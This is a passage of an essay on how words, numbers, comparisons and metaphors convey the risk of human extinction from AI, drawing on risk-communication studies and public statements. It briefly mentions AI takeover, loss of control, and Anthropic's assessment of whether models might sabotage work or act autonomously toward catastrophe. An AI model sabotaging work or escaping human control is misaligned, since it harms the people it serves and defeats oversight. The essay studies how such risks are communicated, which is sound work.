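Defining a word doesn't ensure that readers will use the definition. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to over 11,000 people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90%, but the vast majority took it to mean around 70%, according to Budescu's university, Fordham. People also took the words for low probabilities to mean higher probabilities than the IPCC intended. Participants' interpretations matched the official definitions 27%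 of the time when they saw only words, and 40% when a numerical range followed the words in brackets.

Oddly, the match was only 40% even though the answer was on the page. Budescu suggested to Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the study for the news site SciDev.Net, that people had let their opinions about the climate influence their answers. An IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change the format, since officials from 195 countries had attended the launch of a report and none had seriously objected. But the board that approved "serious possibility" hadn't objected either, so a lack of objections doesn't show that people understand a phrase the same way.

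The IPCC's definitions may have caused some of the confusion, because they overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything that is "very likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They asked 924 people, about half of them Australian, for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability meant in each of eight sentences. They then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

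The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the range appeared in brackets. It was only about 40% when people could open a table of definitions or hover over the phrase to see its range, and about half of those people never looked. An AI company that defined "very low" in an appendix could expect many readers to miss the definition.

"Unlikely" produced the worst match of the four phrases Wintle and colleagues tested, and best estimates varied much more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely". In an earlier American survey by Budescu's group, which Wintle and colleagues cite, the average readings of "unlikely" and "likely" were only ten points apart, at 44% and 54%.

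People can misinterpret words for rare events by even more. European rules on drug labels use "rare" only for side effects seen in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 patients. When *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled the results of several studies, people took "rare" to mean 10% on average, at least 100 times too high. If people read "very low risk" similarly, a company trying to reassure the public about a tiny danger could leave many readers thinking it was substantial.

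### Does a worse outcome raise the number?

The number people attach to a word also depends on the event. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor meant by, say, a "slight chance" of warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer. People gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, probably because serious illnesses tend to be rarer. Once they learned that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity but fell for life-threatening ones.

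Even people who use these words professionally can interpret them differently depending on how common the event is. In experiments reported in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986), weather forecasters judged statements about medical cases and took words such as "possible" to mean a higher probability when the condition was more common.

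Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, tested how people choose and interpret words for probability. They told some Boston students that there was a 10% chance of a devastating hurricane, and others that there was a 10% chance of a few early snow flurries, then asked them to choose words for a television forecast. The students chose stronger words for the hurricane. Other students were told that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and guessed its probability. Their most common answer was 1% to 10% for the hurricane and 10% to 33% for the flurries.

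Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate the probability of serious dangers and listeners correct for it. This works well enough in conversation, but a scale such as the IPCC's prevents the speaker from exaggerating. Listeners who still correct for exaggeration will underestimate the danger.

Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) disputed this result because hurricanes in Boston are both rarer and more severe than snow flurries. In their three studies of environmental risks, people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more severe.

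Their evidence on severity itself is better, but it doesn't show how people would interpret "unlikely" in a sentence about human extinction. Extinction is as severe as an outcome can be, which might raise the probability people take the word to mean, but it has never happened, which might lower it. The drop that Weber and Hilton found for life-threatening illnesses is another reason not to assume that this probability keeps rising with severity. "Unlikely" will probably still mean something different in a sentence about extinction than in one about AI taking jobs, even in the same report.

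### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Words can also direct attention toward or away from an event. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on almost 40 years of research, Teigen (2025) recalls an experiment with two imaginary forecasters. One thought it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, the other "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants believed that the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds thought the first forecaster had been more right.

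Teigen and Wibecke Brun later devised a simple test of a phrase's direction, in which people finish a sentence that uses it. People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because" with reasons for a rise, such as higher demand. They complete "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because" with reasons against one, such as new oil fields. People largely agree on a phrase's direction, although they disagree about what number it stands for.

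A phrase's direction can affect decisions. In one of Teigen and Brun's experiments, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment that had "some possibility" of helping as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

The most thorough recent evidence comes from *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), which reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability on average (24%) than "a small possibility" (19%). Yet "unlikely" drew their attention away from the flood when they had to explain a flood forecast. 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

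"Unlikely" also suggested disagreement among scientists. In one experiment, 48% of participants thought that a climate scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". In another, people estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with an IPCC projection that warming would reach 3°C. The average estimate was 42 when the IPCC called this "unlikely", 59 when it gave "a small probability" and 62 when it gave "a 10–33% probability".

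The effect on concern was less consistent. The three wordings of the 3°C projection caused about the same concern, but in a later experiment "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". In an earlier study with a computer game, people were also less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

The experiments did not test statements about AI, but if the results carry over, "AI is unlikely to cause human extinction" and "there is a small chance that AI will cause human extinction" would leave readers with similar numbers and opposite impressions. Switching to a percentage doesn't entirely avoid the problem. When participants read "10–33% probability", 79% said that it drew their attention to the possibility that the warming would happen, about the same as for "a small probability". "A 10% chance of extinction"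 is more precise than "unlikely", but it probably also draws readers' attention to the possibility of extinction.

### What "could" leaves out

Teigen and colleagues found that when ordinary people explained why something was dangerous, they mentioned probability in less than 15% of cases. They usually used the word "can" instead, saying for example that mountain climbing is risky because "you can fall and be killed".

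"Can" and "possible" convey very little about probability. Teigen told a class about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When asked to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win ___", 80% of the students wrote $1,000. They again wrote $1,000 when completing "In this lottery, it is almost impossible to win ___".

People tend to use "can" and "possible" for extreme values. Teigen and colleagues showed people how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted and asked them to complete sentences about such a battery. People tended to choose times at the top of the range, which few batteries reached, when the sentence was about how long it "can" last. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon found the same pattern with "possible" in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, while people associated "certain" with the lowest values.

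Harm from AI also ranges from a few deaths to human extinction. A writer who asks what AI "could" do will therefore be drawn to extinction, just as Teigen's students were drawn to the top prize. The resulting sentence may be true, but it doesn't indicate how likely extinction is. Both Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the probability above 10%, and someone who puts it at 1 in a million can agree that AI "could kill all humans". The battery experiments measured which values people find natural with a word, so they don't show that "could" makes readers think extinction is more probable.

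Kent wanted to reserve "possible", and synonyms such as "could" and "might", for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, to alert officials that they might need a contingency plan. For someone who thinks any probability of extinction is guesswork, "AI could kill everyone" may be the most honest wording. But Kent warned that readers stop paying attention if writers use "possible" for too many trivial things. He also insisted that writers not add adjectives to it, because "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" suggest odds without stating any.

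### The words that AI researchers and companies use

In September 2026, Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported. Much like Kent's "serious possibility", "meaningful risk" doesn't specify a probability, and "the very near term" doesn't specify a date. "Meaningful" presumably describes a risk large enough to matter, but how large that is depends on the stakes. Most people would consider a 1% chance of permanently losing control of civilization meaningful, but not a 1% chance of missing a train.

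Christiano was much more specific in April 2023, when he published a 22% probability of an AI takeover and a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Readers can't assume either number applies to the 2026 warning, which covered a different period and came after three more years of progress in AI.

Companies mostly use words at the low end of the scale. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage people's work or otherwise act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible" and gave no percentage for "very low". A reader who learned that a later model's risk was "low" would know that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not whether it had gone from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or from 1% to 5%.

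It is also hard to judge whether Anthropic's phrase directs attention toward a catastrophe or away from it. In the experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, "the likelihood is low" worked much like "unlikely", and 86% of participants gave reasons why the flood might not happen, compared with 43% for "there is a small probability". "Very low" by itself would probably direct attention away from a catastrophe, and "not completely negligible" directs some of it back.

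Anthropic's "very low" rating covers harmful actions by particular models already in use, whereas Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers everything that current and future AI systems might do within ten years. Readers could easily think the two contradict each other, but they are compatible.

A "low" risk rating sometimes describes a model's abilities rather than the probability of harm. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated models as "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI defined these levels by what a model could do, for example how much it could help an attacker, so a "low" rating meant that the model lacked certain abilities. The chance of an attack also depends on how many people try, which the rating did not measure.

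The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts wrote with the backing of 30 countries, described disagreement in January 2025 about whether people will lose control of AI within the next several years. Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The passage gives no percentages for these terms. "Likely" would mean 55% to 80% on the US intelligence scale and more than 66% on the IPCC's, while neither scale defines "modest". The description would fit estimates ranging from 5% to 60% as well as estimates ranging from 30% to 90%.

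### The case for words

There are still good reasons to use words instead of numbers, most commonly to avoid false precision. An expert whose view is "small, but I wouldn't rule it out" may feel that writing "3%" implies a calculation they never did. Wintle and colleagues report that analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit objected to numbers for this reason but got used to them over an eight-year trial. The numbers also made people pay more attention to the analysts' judgments.

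Patt and Schrag add that most people find words more natural than numbers for expressing confidence about one-time events. Words also let experts who can't agree on a number publish a joint conclusion, when they might otherwise say nothing about the danger.

Teigen thinks researchers have been too quick to treat words as bad substitutes for numbers, because words also convey what the speaker thinks the listener should do. Someone who says "a small chance" rather than "unlikely" is usually advising people to take the danger seriously.

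The problem with all these arguments is that listeners supply their own numbers anyway. When the State Department's planners read "serious possibility", they assumed odds that were too low. Kent's board discovered that people who agree on a word may have different odds in mind. A vague word also doesn't show how uncertain the speaker is. Someone who is confident that a risk is close to 3%, and someone who thinks it could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, might both call it "very low". Stating the range would express the second person's uncertainty far better.

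Stating a probability as a number doesn't change the quality of the estimate. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cautions that probabilities based on judgment are often overconfident and inconsistent. Numbers may still be safer than words for the speaker's reputation. *When unlikely outcomes occur* describes experiments in which people saw a forecast that an event probably wouldn't happen, then learned that it had. The forecaster lost the least credibility when the forecast was a number. This matters for experts who forecast AI disasters short of extinction.

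Speakers can also combine words and numbers, though the order seems to matter. People often associate "unlikely" with outcomes so extreme that they never occur. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites an experiment in which people made this association with "unlikely (20% chance)" but not with "20% chance (unlikely)".

### "Somewhat likely" in a poll

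When a poll asks whether AI is "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" or "not at all likely" to end humanity, respondents answer with verbal probabilities that the pollster has to interpret. Suppose 40% of respondents choose "somewhat likely". The poll results would be the same whether each of them means a 5% chance or a 40% chance, but they would add 2 percentage points to the public's average estimate in the first case and 16 in the second.

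People may choose different words even when they accept the same number. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, told some participants that a traveler to Calcutta had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria, and told others the same about a traveler to Honolulu. According to Patt and Schrag's summary, the Calcutta group tended to choose stronger descriptions, such as "somewhat unlikely" instead of "quite unlikely", and later remembered the probability as higher, perhaps because people associate malaria more with Calcutta. Similarly, two people who both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% might describe it differently because one has seen many films about machines that kill people.

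"Likely" can also mean "typical". Teigen and colleagues showed people a range of possible costs for a highway. Most people (79%) called a cost in a narrow middle band likely, though that band had a 16% chance of containing the true cost. Few said the same about the highest or lowest group of costs, though each also had a 16% chance. A respondent who ticks "somewhat likely" for extinction might therefore mean that it is a typical ending for stories about advanced AI.

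This makes it risky to compare answers about different dangers. If 50% of people call mass unemployment from AI "somewhat likely" and 20% say the same of extinction, more people probably worry about unemployment as a realistic prospect, but it doesn't follow that they consider it two and a half times as probable. A change in one question over time is easier to interpret, if people keep using the words the same way. Pollsters could check this by also asking some respondents for a percentage, though those answers would depend on how the pollsters asked.

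## Do comparisons with nuclear war, pandemics or plane crashes inform or mislead?

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the best-known public warning about extinction from AI. The one-sentence statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It gives no probability, in numbers or in words. The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

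"Alongside" puts the three dangers on the same list of priorities but doesn't imply that they are equally likely or equally deadly. Headlines strengthened the comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its title. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* went a little further, and TechTarget wrote that the statement "bluntly equates" the dangers.

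Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had reasons for the comparison that don't depend on the risks being equal. He wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built an atomic bomb. He also pointed out that few people thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

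A few days later, the research organization Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 2,407 US adults. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Many who agreed can't have been very afraid, because 68% of the public worried about AI "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives. The most common estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was 15%.

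In a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities asked 342 people who disagreed with the statement to explain why. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems mattered more. Younger people were more likely than older people to give this reason (43% versus 28%). One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad," and many named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Another 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet.

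Some of these people may have rejected the comparison rather than the concern. Readers might take the statement to mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war, or only that governments should have a plan for both. The surveys can't show whether mentioning nuclear war raised or lowered support, because nobody saw a version without it. People may also have come up with their stated reasons afterward.

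The comparison put an unfamiliar danger next to familiar ones. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. It estimated that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. To people who had never thought of AI as a possible cause of extinction, the statement could have made AI seem a more serious danger or its signatories seem less credible.

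### Size, kind and acceptability

People use comparisons for three purposes. The first is to convey the size of a probability. For example, a 10% chance is slightly smaller than the chance of tossing three heads in a row. The second is to convey the kind of danger. Whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%, AI resembles a pandemic in that it could cross borders and governments would have to prepare in advance. The third is to argue that a risk is unacceptable, for example by asking who would board an airplane with those odds of crashing. The Center for AI Safety's sentence compared kinds of danger, but the headlines presented it as a comparison of size.

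The chemical industry had trouble with the third use in the 1980s. Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual in 1988 for plant managers who had to explain toxic emissions to their neighbors. Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* ranks comparisons by how well the public was likely to receive them. Comparisons of the same risk before and after a factory installs new equipment are near the top, as are comparisons with an official standard. Comparisons between unrelated risks are at the bottom. An example is telling people at a public meeting that the emissions are less dangerous than their drive there. The manual warns that this will probably cause outrage, because listeners will take it to mean that anyone who drives has no right to object. Driving is also voluntary, familiar and under the driver's control.

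This ranking was based on experience and did badly in tests. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four groups of people to judge the manual's 14 examples and found no correlation between their judgments and the ranking. Critics objected that the imaginary town in the study was too calm, so Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, added an angry town and asked more than 200 New Jersey residents, but still found no correlation.

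In *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims*, Johnson (2004) added the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you" to risk comparisons, and people rated the comparisons no worse. But reading the comparisons didn't significantly lower people's estimates of the risk, so an audience can like a comparison without being persuaded by it.

Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, found a larger effect, which an opponent could easily undo. They asked 117 people to imagine themselves as jurors in a case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All the jurors read that attending the school for three years added 0.23 in a million to a student's lifetime risk of death. The groups then received different information:

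| Information | Jurors | Average perceived risk (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk alone | 30 | 3.5 | 54% |
| The risk and a table of larger risks, such as diet soda and peanut butter, with an expert's reassurance | 27 | 2.5 | 30% |
| The same table and reassurance, followed by another expert's criticism | 60 | 3.5 | 52% |

The critic argued that people choose to eat peanut butter but children don't choose to breathe asbestos, and that accepting one risk doesn't make a smaller one acceptable. The groups were small, and the trial was artificial. Still, the public usually hears analogies about AI during arguments, where someone will soon point out their flaws, so their effect may not last.

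The choice of other risks to display also matters. A "risk ladder" lists levels of a danger from lowest to highest, often with a familiar equivalent next to each. IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder* shows levels of radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, next to numbers of cigarettes smoked per day. In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine a certain level of radon or asbestos in their homes. The same level seemed more threatening when it was three-quarters of the way up the ladder than when it was a quarter of the way up. Position on the ladder affected people's intentions to fix the problem in only one of the two experiments.

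A designer could produce the same effect with AI estimates. A 10% chance of extinction would be at the top of a ladder of everyday accidents, but near the bottom of a ladder of P(doom) estimates that ended with Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Ezra Karger's team showed college graduates a ladder of the first kind, a list of rare events, before the graduates gave their much lower estimates.

### Beasts, viruses and arms races

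Metaphors also compare dangers, usually without numbers. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to suggest policing and punishment than those who read that it was a "virus", who more often suggested dealing with its causes. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, concludes from psychological research on subjects such as crime and illness that metaphors can unconsciously change behavior.

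That is too confident. Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) repeated the crime experiment four times, adding a version without a metaphor, and found that the metaphors had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that public opinion about crime had changed since the original experiment, and they found the effect again when they allowed for this. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard (2002) had already pooled earlier research and found that metaphorical messages were more persuasive than literal ones on average. The correlation was only about 0.07, so using a metaphor explained about half of 1% of the variation in people's responses. Stephanie Van Stee's meta-analysis (2018) also found a small advantage for metaphorical messages.

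"Arms race" is probably the most influential metaphor in AI policy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of describing AI and found that competition was the most common. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that scholars mostly reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has many civilian uses and is not a particular weapon.

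GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the most relevant experiment, a survey in which all the respondents read that an "AI arms race" was beginning. Because there was no comparison group that hadn't read this, the survey doesn't show how the phrase affects readers. Some respondents then read a warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The warning reduced agreement with more US investment in military AI by 27% when it came with a quotation from Elon Musk, but had little effect when it came with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

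In an experiment on emphasis framing, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* found that people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than those who read about it as a "Pandora's box".

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied whether a text described AI in human terms while keeping its content the same. For example, some of the 815 participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". These changes in wording had little or no effect on participants' views about losing control of AI, its effect on society or the value of safety testing.

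A separate group of 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI, including a passage that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues did not test the articles without the nuclear comparison, so the comparison may not have contributed to the change.

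FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and to add that it isn't conscious. In focus groups and interviews, this seemed to reassure people who had expected AI to "take over". But AI could be dangerous without being conscious, just as a virus can, so its lack of consciousness isn't a reason to fear extinction less. The institute wanted people to think about present harms, such as biased policing, and it recommends "echo" and "amplification" as metaphors for the way AI repeats and spreads social bias.

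### Airliners, revolvers and lightning

Sandman (1993) begins the checklist in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* by asking communicators whether they are sure of the data about both risks. Nobody can be sure of the data on AI extinction, but a comparison can still be more or less apt in other ways. The table sets four common comparisons against an estimate like Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", rounded to 10%.

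| Danger | Probability | Evidence | Period | Benefits | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 10% | Expert judgment | Ten years | Possibly very large | Most people have no say |
| An airliner that may crash | 10% | Tests and accident records | One flight | A trip | Passengers can refuse |
| Russian roulette | 1 in 6 | The number of chambers | One pull of the trigger | None | The player can refuse |
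| Nuclear war | Disputed | Two wartime bombings, known arsenals, near misses | Continuing | Deterrence, according to supporters | Most people have no say |
| Death by lightning | 1 in 300,000 | Counts of deaths | A lifetime | None | Nobody agrees to it, but people can take shelter |

The plane-crash comparison became popular in March 2023, when Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin opened a *New York Times* essay by asking whether readers would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. The comparison accurately conveys the size of the number, but it also gives the AI estimate the authority of aircraft engineers, who would have test results and accident records to support such a warning.

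Comparing AI to an airliner makes AI look worse in some respects and better in others. Passengers can't get off a plane in midair, whereas governments and companies would have some time over ten years to notice a problem and stop. A trip is also a small benefit, and there are safer planes. Someone who hopes that AI will cure their fatal illness may feel more like a patient on a dangerous flight to the only hospital that can treat them. But that patient chooses to fly and risks mainly their own life, while the risk from AI also falls on people who never agreed to it and on their children.

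The comparison with Russian roulette has a similar problem with consent, and its odds are wrong for AI. Toby Ord used the image in *The Precipice* (2020) for his estimate of 1 in 6, which covers existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years. His estimate for AI alone was 1 in 10. A revolver would need 10 chambers to match that, and 20 to match AI researchers' median of 5%. Russian roulette is also pointless, so the comparison implies that developing AI has no benefits that could justify the risk, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does.

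Lightning usually serves to make a risk sound negligible. A 10% chance is 30,000 times as large as the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, so the comparison is accurate only for someone who already considers AI extinction extremely unlikely. It misleads even if the odds are equal. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 300,000 risk from lightning means about 27,000 deaths, spread over many decades. A 1 in 300,000 risk of extinction has the same expected number of deaths, but almost certainly nobody dies, and otherwise everybody does. People who would accept the first might reasonably refuse the second, since no one would be left to recover. (Some speakers also confuse being struck with being killed, although about nine in ten people who are struck survive.)

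Nuclear war is a better match for the kind of danger AI poses. Both risks cross borders, both involve rivalry between governments, and most of the people in danger have no say. Which risk is larger depends on the outcome. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI about five times as high a chance as nuclear weapons of causing extinction by 2100 (0.38% against 0.074%). For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, they gave nuclear weapons the higher chance (4% against 2.13%). By these estimates, describing AI risk as "on par with nuclear war" understates AI's chance of causing extinction and overstates its chance of causing such a catastrophe.

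Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb does, but AI has caused no similar catastrophe, and Hatz notes that there is no comparable agreement about its danger. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons don't depend on a close resemblance between the two technologies. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that preserved one country's lead could fail for the same reason.

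Pandemics have happened many times, so researchers can estimate how often they occur and how many people they kill. But none has come close to killing everyone, so the comparison supports Hendrycks's point about preparing early much better than it supports any probability of extinction.

### Holding AI to the limits for planes and reactors

The airliner analogy can be made more precise by looking at how much risk regulators allow on real airliners. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permits less risk when a failure would do more harm. According to *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a forum post that collects such limits, the FAA allows minor failures between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 flight hours, but requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours.

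The FAA's figure of one in a billion per flight hour came partly from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the plane's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that about 100 different failures could bring down a plane and divided that limit equally among them, which allowed each failure one accident per billion hours.

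An hourly limit can make a catastrophic AI risk look small. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.2 in a million per hour, close to the accident rate that the regulators started from. An AI company could therefore claim that its technology was about as safe as the airliners of that time. The claim would be absurd, because a flight lasts hours and a crash kills hundreds of people at most, whereas the AI risk would last ten years and could kill eight billion.

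Limits for nuclear power are easier to compare because they are yearly. Each reactor usually has one limit for serious core damage and another for a large release of radioactive material. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, another version of the forum post, lists US limits of 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large release. France's limits are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

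A 10% risk of extinction over ten years, or about 1.05% a year, is roughly 100 times the US limit for reactor core damage and 1,000 times the limit for a large release. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is still five times the limit for a large release. Extinction would be far worse than a nuclear accident, so a regulator who set lower limits for worse outcomes would set a much lower one for extinction. By that standard, most published estimates, including those of self-described skeptics, imply a risk far too high to accept.

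The main objection to these comparisons is that engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor accident, but nobody can do the same for AI. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million attempts. Engineers can test pumps thousands of times and combine the results for a whole plant. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, and the path from a faulty model to human extinction would also depend on what people do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article about discussions at the AI Action Summit, covers the aviation limit under the heading "Beware the analogy" and reports that participants stressed how hard it would be to set similar limits for advanced AI.

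Advocates of numerical limits accept much of this. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in a paper also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies set a numerical limit on risk and use it to help set capability thresholds, rather than to approve models directly. Capability thresholds specify abilities that a model must not have without stronger safeguards. The paper describes risk limits as more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate. Testers can check whether a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack much more easily than they can calculate the chance of a disaster.

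Nuclear engineers also began without much of an accident record. The first major US study of reactor risk appeared in 1975, four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and relied heavily on models. Such calculations can be too optimistic when they treat failures as independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators. Estimating the risk was still useful, because engineers had to list the ways an accident could happen and could then work on the most likely ones. But they could start from data on how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, and AI developers have much less data of that kind.

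The strongest reply is that developers should have to prove the risk is acceptable. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicine. Nuclear regulators also expect an operator to show that a plant meets the limit, and some of the researchers in Hatz's review want the same rule for AI. If a developer couldn't show that the risk of extinction was below, say, 1 in 10 million a year, the uncertainty would count against releasing the model. Hardly any developer could meet that standard today, since an argument for such a tiny risk would itself have to be almost certainly right. The rule could therefore stop the most advanced AI development altogether. Whether someone sees that as a fault or as the rule's purpose depends on how much they think the world would lose by waiting.

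## Do extinction warnings change public concern and support for policy?

A month after the Center for AI Safety released its 2023 statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's complaint that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. Many critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right about ordinary readers, those readers would care less about such harms just after reading about extinction.

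*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this prediction with 10,800 people, most of them American. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would see different content in similar prose.

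The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is what would happen if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one step and the rest stayed where they were. The same headlines had these effects on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
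|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the chance that some would look significant by luck. After the adjustment, only the 0.18 increase remained statistically significant. The 0.42 drop in perceived impact, the best evidence for distraction in their data, narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category.

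The third experiment found no statistically significant drop, but it could have missed a small one. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points for both likelihood and impact, which makes a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales unlikely. This is good evidence against a large distraction effect among people who have just read a few headlines, but it doesn't show what months of news coverage would do.

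The evidence that the headlines raised concern about extinction is limited by the wording of the capability question, which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. This combines what AI will do with what it could do, so a reader who learned from the headlines that AI could destroy humanity might have given a higher answer without thinking extinction any more probable. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effects they report in the text for existential risk all come from the capability question.

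Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of immediate harms. This is odd if they were picturing human extinction. They may not have been, or a scale that ends at 10 may have left too little room to separate a very bad outcome from the worst one.

### From concern to support for policy

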